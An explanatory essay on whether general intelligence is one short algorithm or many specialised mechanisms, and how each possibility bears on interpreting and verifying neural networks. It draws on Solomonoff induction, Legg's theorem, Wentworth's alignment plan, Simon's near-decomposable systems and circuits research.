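# The unity or modularity of intelligence and the tractability of interpretability

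## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Some researchers hold the compact-core view, that it rests mainly on one short algorithm that works across domains. Others hold the collection view, that it consists of many different mechanisms, each useful for a limited range of tasks. Michael Nielsen discusses both positions in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. A simple algorithm would explain thought as Newton's law of gravitation explained the seemingly unrelated behavior of comets, planets and tides. For the opposing position, Nielsen cites Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who thought the mind's power came from its diversity rather than from any single principle.

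The dispute matters in practice because companies train AI models whose inner workings nobody designed, and people would like to know why a model gives the answers it gives and what it will do in untested situations. Would that be easier if intelligence were one short algorithm, or if it were many different mechanisms? Either answer seems plausible. Researchers might need to find a single algorithm only once and could then read it, a hope that Anna Salamon, Stephen Rayhawk and János Kramár examined in 2010, but that algorithm might also be the part that is hard to analyze. Researchers might be able to study many small mechanisms one at a time, or there might be too many to study.

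### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It multiplies its input by weights, adds up the results, applies simple fixed operations, and repeats this through a series of layers to produce an output. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They depend on the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

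The weights start out random, and a training program, not a person, adjusts them. For each example in turn, the program runs the network, measures how wrong the output is, calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it.

A language model is a network that has learned in this way to predict the next piece of a text. *microgpt* (2026), a guide by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents a 200-line program that trains a very small one, with 4,192 weights, on about 32,000 first names, letter by letter. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the model produces new names such as "kamon" and "karai". The error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next letter. It falls from 3.3 to about 2.37, which means that the correct letter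 typically gets a probability of 1 in 27 at the start, which is pure guessing, and about 1 in 11 at the end.

Karpathy's model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each letter position it holds a list of 16 numbers, which at first encodes only the letter and its place in the name. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in. The list is called the residual stream. One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and the rest works on each position separately. Large models are arranged the same way, but with lists of more than 10,000 numbers and over a hundred layers.

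Suppose the model is partway through "emma", at the second "m". A record that a vowel came shortly before would help it predict the next letter. After training, one direction in the residual stream, meaning one fixed pattern of proportions among the 16 numbers, might represent this. A direction that stands for a concept or property is called a feature. Some attention weights would pick out the earlier "e" and add the pattern to the numbers at the second "m". Other weights would then use the pattern to raise the scores of some letters and lower the scores of others. Features and weights connected in this way to carry out one computation form a circuit.

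The vowel is Karpathy's illustration of what a model could learn, and the rest of the circuit is invented to go with it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the real example of curve detectors in image-recognition networks, which are features that respond to curves and feed into neurons for more complex shapes. The survey defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features overlap.

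Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate every activation, so a newcomer may wonder why a translation is needed at all. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, grant that this amounts to a complete description, but neither they nor anyone they knew could say how a network tells a cat from a dog. They suggest filling the gap with an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a powerful network directly, with no training. A person can understand a good deal about a network without meeting that high standard.

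### Three things that can be short or long

The claim that "intelligence is a short algorithm" can describe the program that trains a model, the way the trained model reasons, or everything the trained model contains, including its knowledge. People who argue about the claim do not always mean the same thing by it.

The training program is short compared with the weights it produces. Karpathy's earlier project *nanoGPT* reproduces the 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 from two files of about 300 lines each. At 40 characters a line, the files total about 24 kilobytes. The weights, at two bytes each, fill about 250 megabytes, ten thousand times as much. A complete miniature of ChatGPT, including its web interface, takes around 8,000 lines, according to Simon Willison's *nanochat* (2025). The difference in size is even greater for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose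 weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, with about 104 billion in use at any one time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Programs that train models with hundreds of billions of weights are longer than Karpathy's because they must spread the work over thousands of chips and keep the arithmetic stable, but by Karpathy's account none of the additions changes the core algorithm.

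Biology offers a rough parallel. Nielsen puts the whole genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees at roughly 250 million bits and, since nobody knows how much of that concerns the brain, assumes half, or 125 million bits, for the sake of argument. A coarse list of the connections in one human brain would take about 70 quadrillion bits, which is far more than the genome can hold, so the genome can contain only a plan for growing those connections.

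Stored knowledge, on the other hand, takes a long description, and clever reasoning can't shorten it much. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which adults know are made of rubber or foil, are held by children and clowns, and include a red one in a famous song. None of these facts follows from anything else. People have this kind of knowledge about each of the roughly 30,000 categories of object they recognise, and their language adds more than a megabyte, so any system, artificial or not, needs a lot of information to know what people know. On this argument, most of the information in a trained network comes from the world and hardly any from the code.

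That leaves the way the trained model reasons, and how long a description of it would be is in dispute. A model that solves an unfamiliar problem may be applying one general procedure to its stored facts, or it may be combining thousands of heuristics, simple learned rules that each work in a limited set of situations. We can't tell which from the brevity of the training program, because "adjust the weights until the predictions improve" could lead to either. We can't tell from the size of the weights file either, because several terabytes might hold a page of reasoning procedure and a very large number of facts.

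Nielsen leaned towards a simple algorithm as a research bet, but did not believe that any program of up to a thousand lines would implement artificial intelligence. Whether that forecast was right depends on what counts as the program. Karpathy's 200 lines of code make it look too cautious if only the training algorithm counts, but it was surely right if the program has to include what the finished system has learned.

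### Length and division into parts

The description length of a thing is the length of its shortest full specification. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, despite centuries of instruction books. A handful of rules captures a little of the skill, but a great deal of it still depends on the remaining rules, however many there are.

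Whether a system divides into parts is another matter. A module is a part that does a definable job and interacts little with the rest, so that a person can study it alone. Systems can be short or long with modules, and short or long without them:

- A simple sorting program takes a few lines: go through the list, swap any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeat until there is nothing left to swap. It is short and all of a piece, since no single line does a share of the sorting by itself.
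- A car engine has a fairly short description, and it comes apart. A mechanic can test the water pump on a bench.
- A phone book is long, because no entry follows from the others. It also divides perfectly, and a reader can check one number without opening the rest of the book.
- The present state of the weather is long as well, with a temperature, a pressure and a wind at every point, and within days each region affects its neighbours. A forecaster cannot cut out France and treat it alone.

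The laws that govern the weather fit on a page, but its state does not, so here too the length of the description depends on whether one is describing the laws or the state.

A short description can also be useless to a reader. In 2017 the company DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go using only games against itself. Its weights have a short specification in the strict sense: the training program, the rules of Go, and the random numbers used along the way, which another short program can generate. Anyone with enough computing power could rebuild the network from these. But unpacking the specification takes an immense calculation, and reading it doesn't explain why the network rates one move above another. So Lillicrap and Kording's point about Go holds only for descriptions that a person could follow. Interpretability needs descriptions of that kind, so a core that was short only in the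 strict sense would be little help.

### Compact and ensemble intelligence

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the web forum LessWrong, turned the two views into explicit hypotheses. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* (DragonGod, 2022) defines general intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, a phrase from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An optimiser here is any procedure that searches for good solutions.

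The compact hypothesis states that some optimisers work efficiently on the whole range of real-world problems without being assemblies of narrower optimisers. They need not work on every problem a mathematician could invent. The hypothesis requires efficiency because blind trial and error would also eventually solve any finite problem. The ensemble hypothesis states that no such optimisers exist, or that they are hopelessly slow. On this view, a general optimiser is a collection of narrow ones plus machinery that selects, generates and coordinates them.

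"Compact" here means "not composed of parts with narrower uses", so it is more about modularity than length. DragonGod's example is AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that weighs every possible program that could account for its observations. AIXI's definition is very short, but DragonGod does not count it as compact, presumably because it amounts to an ensemble of all programs. The compact-core view, as most people hold it, requires a single algorithm that is also short.

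DragonGod expects the hypotheses to differ most visibly in how learning transfers between fields. If intelligence is compact, getting better at prediction in one field should improve prediction in many others, whereas if it is an ensemble, each field has to be learned separately. A reader replied that this left out a possibility, and distinguished three kinds of agent: one that applies a single process to everything, one with a fixed stock of special-purpose processes, and one that builds special-purpose processes as it needs them. The reader argued that improving the building method would help in every field, even though each process it built was narrow. DragonGod answered that the ensemble hypothesis had mostly meant this third kind, since a fixed stock could never cover the variety of real problems, but maintained that a better builder learns the next field faster without becoming more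 accurate in the fields it has already learned.

The builder is an awkward case for interpretability because what researchers can find in a model depends on where the building happens. Training is a general method that produces specialised machinery. If all the building happens during training, the general part is the short training program, which everyone can already read, and the finished model contains only the collection of specialised machinery. If the model also learns to build new procedures while it works on a problem, its weights contain something general to look for.

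### Understanding a model and verifying a property

Verification means establishing that a model has some property on all inputs, or on a stated range of them, not just on those tested. This can be possible without understanding how the model works. For example, the loop that prints names in Karpathy's program stops after 16 letters, so anyone who reads that line can verify, without looking at the weights, that the model will never print a longer name.

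Other properties depend on the weights. Karpathy mentions that "q" and "u" tend to appear together in names, so one might ask whether the trained model always gives "u" the highest score after a "q". The letters before the "q" also affect the scores, and the longest input the model accepts has 14 of them, which makes about 6 × 10¹⁹ combinations. That is too many to test, even for a model with only 4,192 weights. A researcher who had found the circuit responsible could explain why "u" usually scores highest and still have missed a sequence of letters after which another letter scores higher. Verifying the property requires an argument that covers every case, such as a calculated limit on how far the earlier letters can shift the scores.

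## The case that intelligence has a short core that could be found and read

If one short algorithm accounts for most of intelligence, people might learn it once, recognise it in every capable AI system, and prove things about it. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, asked how likely that is. They define the "intelligibility" of intelligence as the extent to which efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles, as much of physics does. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had a similar idea when he guessed that human-level AI might require 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, with the theorists' work coming first. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead saw the human mind as a Swiss army knife, a set of separate solutions to problems our ancestors faced.

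Salamon and colleagues argue that if intelligence is intelligible, humans may be able to design AI systems that are far more capable than people and still demonstrably safe. If it isn't, they expect developers to rely on black boxes too complicated for proofs or advance control. However, intelligibility may also leave the least time to write safety proofs, because researchers waiting for one insight get little warning before it arrives, and superhuman AI systems would then be much better than people at designing their successors.

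Developers have since found a short, general way to train capable AI systems, but the systems are still opaque. Salamon and colleagues wrote about the intelligibility of "AI design", a phrase that can cover both the training program and the system it produces.

Their evidence has the same ambiguity. They reason that if intelligence is intelligible, evolution should be able to make a cleverer animal by adding more copies of existing brain structures, whereas if it is a collection of special tricks, no simple mutation should help much, just as no simple edit turns the first half of the Manhattan phone book into the second. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The common ancestor of humans and cephalopods resembled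 a flatworm, so complex learning seems fairly easy to evolve once nervous systems exist. Both findings are consistent with a short recipe for growing a learner, but they leave open whether the grown animal thinks with one method or thousands, since a bigger brain also has room for more tricks.

Salamon and colleagues also list some evidence against intelligibility. People find their way around easily but struggle with long mental arithmetic, and they seem to handle abstract ideas partly by reusing their machinery for visual imagery. Many specific abilities might therefore add up to what looks like a general one. Human culture has gained from general methods such as science and markets, but also from specific innovations such as potato farming and Arabic numerals. They conclude that the evidence "weakly" favours intelligibility and call it extremely preliminary.

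### A universal predictor that nobody can run

Theory supplies a stronger argument, because a fully general learner already exists on paper. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and it now bears the name Solomonoff induction. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence of 0s and 1s as follows:

1. Take every possible program for some fixed computer, and give a program that is *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.
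2. Throw out every program whose output disagrees with the symbols seen so far.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and of those that print 1 next. Each total, as a share of the two together, is the probability of that symbol.

The weight 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin *n* times, so shorter programs get more weight. Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. If a 20-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 30-bit program prints "01" five times and then only 1s, the first has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, the method would give a probability of about 99.9% that the next digit is 0.

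The length of the program that generates the sequence limits how many mistakes this method can make, where a mistake means giving the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less. With a suitable convention for writing programs, the weights add up to at most 1. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The program that generates the sequence never drops out, so if it is *n* bits long, the total can't fall below its weight, 2⁻ⁿ. The total can therefore halve at most *n* times. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence.

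General-purpose learners of this type fit easily into 100 lines of Python, as Salamon and colleagues point out. But nobody can run them as defined, because nobody can complete the totals in the third step. Some programs compute forever without printing another symbol, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell which ones. Running the programs for longer improves the estimate, but nobody can tell how far off it still is. Even without this problem, there would be too many programs to run, since about 10³⁰ are exactly 100 bits long.

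In 2002, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a related method that searches for fast algorithms. For any problem in a well-defined class, its running time is at most five times the best provable bound, plus a constant so large that the method is useless in practice. A short, general algorithm is therefore easy to find, but the compact-core view requires one that is also fast in practice.

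### What Legg's theorem rules out

Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that, in one sense, a program that can actually be run cannot both come close to Solomonoff's method and stay short. He considered predictors that read the symbols so far and always return a guess at the next one. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program for it. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least *n*, give or take a fixed constant.

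For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every symbol. The first symbol is the opposite of the predictor's first guess. The predictor then receives that symbol as input, the second symbol is the opposite of its next guess, and so on. A program that generates this sequence needs only the predictor and a few lines that flip its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must have a complexity above *n*, so the predictor's complexity can't be much below *n*. Random guessing doesn't help, because the program can always write whichever symbol the predictor assigns the lower probability.

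Elegant universal predictors that run on a computer therefore don't exist. Legg also constructed a predictor that learns everything up to complexity *n* and is only slightly longer than *n* bits. It consists of a short fixed procedure and one enormous number, which takes up nearly all the length and records how many programs of up to *n* bits keep printing forever. A person could understand the procedure in an afternoon, though nobody could work out the number. So the lack of an elegant predictor doesn't imply, as some readers think, that a powerful AI system must be a mess.

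The sequences that force the predictor to be long are also extremely slow to compute. Legg showed that one short predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and follows the first one that matches those symbols. So the theorem allows a short algorithm that eventually learns any pattern a realistic process could generate, but this algorithm needs more than 10⁶⁰ steps for its hundredth prediction. If the predictor must also be quick, the argument about flipped answers applies again, because flipping a guess takes almost no extra time. Every usable predictor therefore fails on some sequence generated by a program about as short and quick as the predictor itself.

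The same paper also shows that for large *n*, starting at around 1,000 bits, no consistent system of mathematics can prove that a given predictor learns all sequences up to complexity *n*. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it was about, which would give a short description of a predictor that has none. The result rules out proofs of near-universal predictive power, but not proofs of more modest properties, such as a limit on the length of a program's output.

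No usable predictor can succeed everywhere, so each one has to rely on assumptions about the kind of world it will meet. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible worlds. For example, of all the sequences that begin with nine 0s, as many continue with a 1 as with a 0. Someone who predicts another 0 is assuming that the world tends to repeat itself. Salamon and colleagues conclude that a general intelligence can exist only if the many tasks it handles have regularities in common. They do not know how much of human success comes from such widely shared regularities and how much from special-case tuning. The theorems don't settle how many assumptions it takes to capture what useful tasks share. If a page is enough, a short and fast core is possible, but if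 it takes a library, the collection view is right.

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposes a way to get an AI system to pursue what people intend, which is called alignment. Researchers would find a short general procedure inside the model and change its goal directly. This assumes that training produces such a procedure. Most alignment proposals instead adjust the training and hope that the right goals result.

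The plan first requires that the model contain a general-purpose search, one procedure that takes any goal and looks for actions that would reach it. A car's navigation program is a simple example, since it can find a route to any address the driver enters. One commenter thought capable models would probably not work like this, because a model can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, and most of the intelligence would lie in how it came up with those. Wentworth answered that good search doesn't try everything. To get through a maze, a program can first ignore the walls, measure the straight-line distance to the exit, and explore the openings that reduce it. That estimate works for any start and exit in any maze, so the program can still use it when the goal changes.

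Another commenter brought up Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with a lot of specialised knowledge about winning. If it were told to collect as many pawns as possible instead, it could still search, but its judgement of positions would be useless and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. Wentworth granted that specialised knowledge makes a program faster at the task it was built for, but he replied that such a program is not generally intelligent, and that general systems are the ones to worry about. On this view, a system that gets a new goal with every request has to rely on knowledge that carries over between goals. The two sides still disagreed about how much speed it gives up by doing so.

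The plan also requires a slot, a place in the model that holds the current goal separately from the procedure that pursues it. Wentworth's evidence is that people take on almost any job. One colleague had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. But a person doing any of these jobs has many goals at once, because a good search splits a problem into subproblems and searches for a solution to each. Wentworth would replace only the outermost goal and leave the subgoals alone, so the plan assumes that there is a single outermost goal and that researchers can tell it from the rest. People may be a poor model for this, because by Wentworth's own account they mostly act from habit, and someone with a fixed outermost goal would be very unlike a normal human.

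Next, researchers have to find the concept they want among the model's own concepts. Wentworth relies here on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world arrive at similar concepts. He expects "user intention" to be easier to locate than "human values", and thinks researchers may have to compose the goal from several of the model's concepts instead of using a single one. A later post on the same forum, *the pointer resolution problem*, objects that even if a model has a concept for what people care about, that concept could be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept may be good enough for predicting text but too vague to serve as the model's goal.

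The last step is to write the concept into the slot. This assumes that the concept keeps its meaning as the model learns more, and that people have chosen the right goal, which the plan does nothing to ensure. Wentworth would not want to try it on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. He also expects researchers would have to repeat this step throughout training, starting while the search is still half-formed, so that a misaligned system never gets the chance to act.

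The plan depends on all these assumptions, but it shows why a short core would be so valuable. Researchers would need to understand only one procedure and one concept in the model to know and control what it was trying to do.

### Simple mathematics inside a large program

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, wants mechanistic transparency, which requires more than control over a system's goal. People must understand a program's internal structure well enough to know how it behaves on any input, whereas most interpretability work explains one output at a time. Filan wants this broader understanding because developers can't simulate every situation a system will meet and need grounds for trusting it before they release it.

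A commenter discussing the idea gave quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, and minimax as examples of mechanistically transparent algorithms. Minimax is the method a simple chess program uses to find the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's strongest replies. The commenter described a person who shows their working in an exam as interpretable but not transparent in this sense. The commenter said that the algorithms seem to be transparent because they have a simple mathematical core, and doubted that a trained general intelligence would have one.

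The commenter imagined asking two chess players, a human and a minimax program, to explain a move. The human says she wanted to be more aggressive. The program answers that it compared 918,912 moves and countermoves, and that this one had the smallest possible loss. Filan agreed that the human's answer is more informative about mistakes in chess. The program's answer is more informative about mistakes in thinking, and it suggests an obvious improvement, looking further ahead. It is also less likely to be made up after the fact.

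Filan believes that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical backbone, and cites progress in probability theory and the theory of rational choice. He doesn't believe that every intelligent system is built on it. This is a serious concession, because a short theory of intelligence could be true without helping anyone read a particular network. He hopes that developers can steer training towards systems that have the backbone. The commenter also argued that the simple theories are too slow to use, so most of what there is to understand in a real system is the tricks that make it fast. Filan replied that such tricks often have simple mathematics behind them too, as they do throughout computer science.

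Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, also distinguishes the principles of intelligence from the systems that embody them. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Salamon and colleagues' paper, expects that looking closely inside language models would reveal "an incredible mess". But a summary of his views in the replies compares intelligence to flight: engineers didn't need to understand everything about birds to grasp a few principles and build aircraft that carry far more than any bird. Soares warns that whoever untangles the mess will see how to make the system more capable, probably before seeing how to aim it.

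### A readable algorithm with unreadable knowledge

Johannes Mayer, in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, proposes writing an algorithm for intelligence by hand. The program would build a model of the world from what it observes and use that model to predict and plan. People could reason about the algorithm because it would stay fixed as the world model grew.

A reader answered that if programmers have to type in facts such as "tires are black", the project will never be finished, and if the program learns them by itself, it will end up with a vast store of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The system's goals will refer to these unlabelled entities, and nobody will know what the goals mean or how they apply in new situations. The reader pointed out that current AI is already in this position. People wrote and understand the code that trains and runs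 a language model, but they can't read what the model has learned.

Mayer agreed that a world model's size makes it hard to interpret, but argued that whoever understands the program that builds it can control its form. Programmers already do something similar when they forbid confusing commands so that others can follow their code. Mayer also suggested limiting how far ahead the system searches, or keeping it from thinking about human psychology. The reader objected that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and that an algorithm that can learn about cars by looking at a street will learn about people the same way. The reader also doubted that controlling the model's form would help enough, and compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to one made of 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. The Python is somewhat easier to read, but still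 far more than anyone would have the patience to work through.

This objection is strongest against the idea that finding the algorithm would be enough. It is weaker against Wentworth's plan, which requires only the part of the content that defines the goal, but that part may not be small. A concept such as "user intention" depends on what the model has learned about people, language and plans, so a researcher who wants to be sure what the concept covers may have to study all of that too.

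### One format throughout

If the learned content has to be long, it would help if it were all in the same format. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) defends today's networks on roughly these grounds. It argues that general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, uniform, connected units, since evolution and engineers have found no other way to produce it. (Neuroscientists' belief in a single learning algorithm for the brain also began with uniformity. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces it to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has much the same structure all over.) Among the known systems of that kind, networks that multiply matrices in step are the easiest to study. Biological neurons fire at different times, and just measuring the strength of their connections can be a massive undertaking. 1a3orn argues that the remaining difficulty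 comes from the subject matter, because any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent most of the world and would be hard to read whatever its design.

Uniformity should also let a tool built for one part of a network work on the others. The layers of a transformer all share one residual stream, so researchers can apply the same method at any layer. One such method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large list. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* goes further, predicting that an AI system's world model will be a separate module made of many parts in a consistent format, each representing a concept that people recognise. Researchers might then be able to interpret the whole module at once.

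But a uniform structure doesn't imply a short algorithm. One reader pointed out to 1a3orn that computers also consist of vast numbers of identical transistors, which run every kind of software. Knowing how transistors work is little help in understanding a tax program. Networks also add some difficulty to that of the subject matter through superposition, as 1a3orn accepted when another reader raised the point.

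Experiments give the one-tool idea some support. McCann (2026) compared small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one of them failed completely on another, where its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. But the two models' residual streams differed by little more than a rotation. After McCann estimated the rotation from a single batch of activations, the first model's list of features worked on the second without retraining.

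Other findings transfer less fully between models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked how models develop attention to the immediately preceding word. This attention emerged in a very similar way across models, and earlier and more steeply in larger ones, but its location in the network was less consistent. Researchers can therefore expect to find the same mechanism in a new model, but they may have to search for its location again. The largest model in McCann's comparison, Pythia-70m, has about 70 million weights, far fewer than today's leading models.

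## The case that many small mechanisms can be understood one by one

Many people who hold the collection view expect to understand a mind one piece at a time, even though they don't expect to find a single algorithm behind it. Marvin Minsky tried to do this for the human mind in his 1987 book *The Society of Mind*, which divides thinking among "agents" that each do something too simple to need any thought. One agent, Builder, stacks blocks into a tower. Minsky breaks this skill down in the section *Components and Connections*, where Builder relies on Get and Put, Get relies on Find, Move and Grasp, and Put also relies on Move.

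In another section of the book, *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky writes that "there is no trick" that makes people intelligent. People inherit many imperfect methods, learn more, and switch to another when one fails. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) complained that AI researchers wanted to explain intelligence as physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible. Minsky thought biology was a better model, because the brain's abilities come from thousands of specialised subsystems.

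Leda Cosmides and John Tooby based their picture of the mind as a Swiss army knife on evolution. In the journal *Cognition*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argued that a general-purpose mechanism would need a general standard of success, and that evolution has none. Their example in *Origins of domain specificity* (1994) is an ancestor who learns to avoid sex with relatives. Generalising this to avoiding relatives altogether, or to not helping them, would be a serious mistake. Some useful facts, such as which plant toxins harm an embryo, are also impossible to learn in one lifetime. And a mechanism with no prior assumptions would have too many possibilities to consider. On this view, evolved minds have built-in knowledge about particular kinds of problem, which Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, call "crib sheets".

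These arguments count against a mind with nothing built in. They are weaker against a short reasoning procedure that draws on a large stock of inherited knowledge. They also apply only loosely to language models, because training supplies a general standard of success (the error in predicting text) and far more examples than anyone could read in a lifetime. The trained model may still contain many pieces of problem-specific knowledge, but a general method produced them.

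Specialisation also doesn't guarantee that a researcher can study each mechanism alone, because a specialised mechanism can still depend on many others. The philosopher Jerry Fodor listed encapsulation among the typical features of a module, meaning that the module works without access to most of what the rest of the mind knows. But evolutionary psychologists usually mean only that a module has a specialised function, as *Modularity in Cognition* points out.

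### Rooms and cubicles

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, explained what else a complex system needs for people to understand it in parts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between its rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at about the same temperature.

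Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable because interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. Each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time the others affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens. If the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions between cubicles, an observer would have to track every cubicle.

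Simon thought that complex systems without this kind of structure might largely "escape our observation and our understanding". Analysing one would require calculating the detailed interactions of all its elementary parts, which would exceed human memory and computing power. He left open how much of the world is nearly decomposable, and how much people fail to notice because it isn't.

He had a reason to expect such structure in living things. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts each and must put down their work whenever the phone rings. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only a little work at each call. The other's unfinished watch falls to pieces every time. If there is a 1% chance of a call while either adds a part, the second watchmaker takes thousands of times as long to finish a watch. Evolution should likewise produce complex organisms much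 faster when it can combine parts that are already stable.

Training adjusts all of a network's weights together and loses no progress between steps, so the watchmaker story gives little reason to expect separate parts in a language model. *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) offers a different reason. It argues that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into layered steps with only a few inputs each, and that deep networks learn well because their layers suit such functions. But a network might calculate the same function in a more tangled way. Even if it doesn't, having few inputs per step doesn't make a system readable. On a computer chip, even programs that nobody can follow run through logic gates with only a handful of inputs each.

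Networks also differ from Simon's building in how they respond to small influences. *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that near-decomposability works less well in non-linear systems, where effects can be out of proportion to their causes. In the building, a small leak of heat has a small effect. But if one room had a sprinkler that went off at 60 degrees, a little heat from next door could set it off and flood the room. Many artificial neurons have a similar threshold and output zero until their inputs add up to more than a certain amount.

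### Simple rules in each layer

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 post, proposes that a trained network is a "bag of heuristics". One heuristic might respond to the name "Michael Jordan" by adding "professional basketball player" to the residual stream. Another might strengthen the signal for "dog" when it receives signals for a dog's ears and snout. A single layer can compute only fairly simple functions, so anything complicated must come from many of them, with later layers combining the results of earlier ones. As evidence, the post cites a study that found language models doing arithmetic with many narrow rules.

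But simple layers are compatible with both views of intelligence. Each step of the sorting program described earlier only swaps two neighbours that are in the wrong order. A network that did this in layer after layer would consist of very simple functions and still run one general algorithm. According to the post, models may search or plan, but would probably do so through heuristics. The post also acknowledges that a researcher could describe almost any system as a bag of heuristics if the bag had no size limit. Its more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces.

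That claim has two weaknesses, both mentioned in the post. First, several parts of a network may share what looks to a person like a single function, in which case no one part contains a rule to read. Second, simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so researchers will collect more evidence for them even if both are common, which is an instance of Simon's worry about what people fail to notice.

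The hope of reading networks piece by piece is older than this post. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and their connections, as early biologists had done with cells. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and people can understand them.
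- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks, which Olah and colleagues call universality.

If true, the first claim would let researchers understand a network's parts, the second would let them understand the connections between those parts, and the third would let them reuse in one model what they had learned from another. The main evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Olah and colleagues found more order in it than they expected. For instance, the network detects cars by combining its window and wheel detectors. To test their understanding of its curve detectors, they set all the weights for one by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

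Olah and colleagues also found neurons that were harder to interpret, including one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that a researcher can't consider separately. They hoped to separate the meanings into pure features, but researchers still dispute how well this can be done.

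### Ten thousand parts

Suppose that researchers have divided a network into 10,000 readable parts, and that each takes an hour to understand. Understanding them all would take one person about five years of full-time work, or a team of fifty about five weeks. The team can split up the work because nobody needs to know what the others have found.

The interactions could take much longer. There are 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 pairs of parts, or about 50 million. At an hour each, checking every pair would take one person 25,000 years. But if each part interacts with only ten others, there are 10,000 × 10 ÷ 2 = 50,000 links, and the team of fifty could study them all in six months. A network with ten times as many parts would have ten times as many links, but about a hundred times as many pairs.

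| | 10,000 parts | 100,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Parts to read | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Links, if each part interacts with ten others | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| All possible pairs | about 50 million | about 5 billion |

The hopeful case therefore depends on each part interacting with only a few others, as well as on the parts being small and simple. A network of 10,000 trivial parts could still be hopeless to study if every part affected every other.

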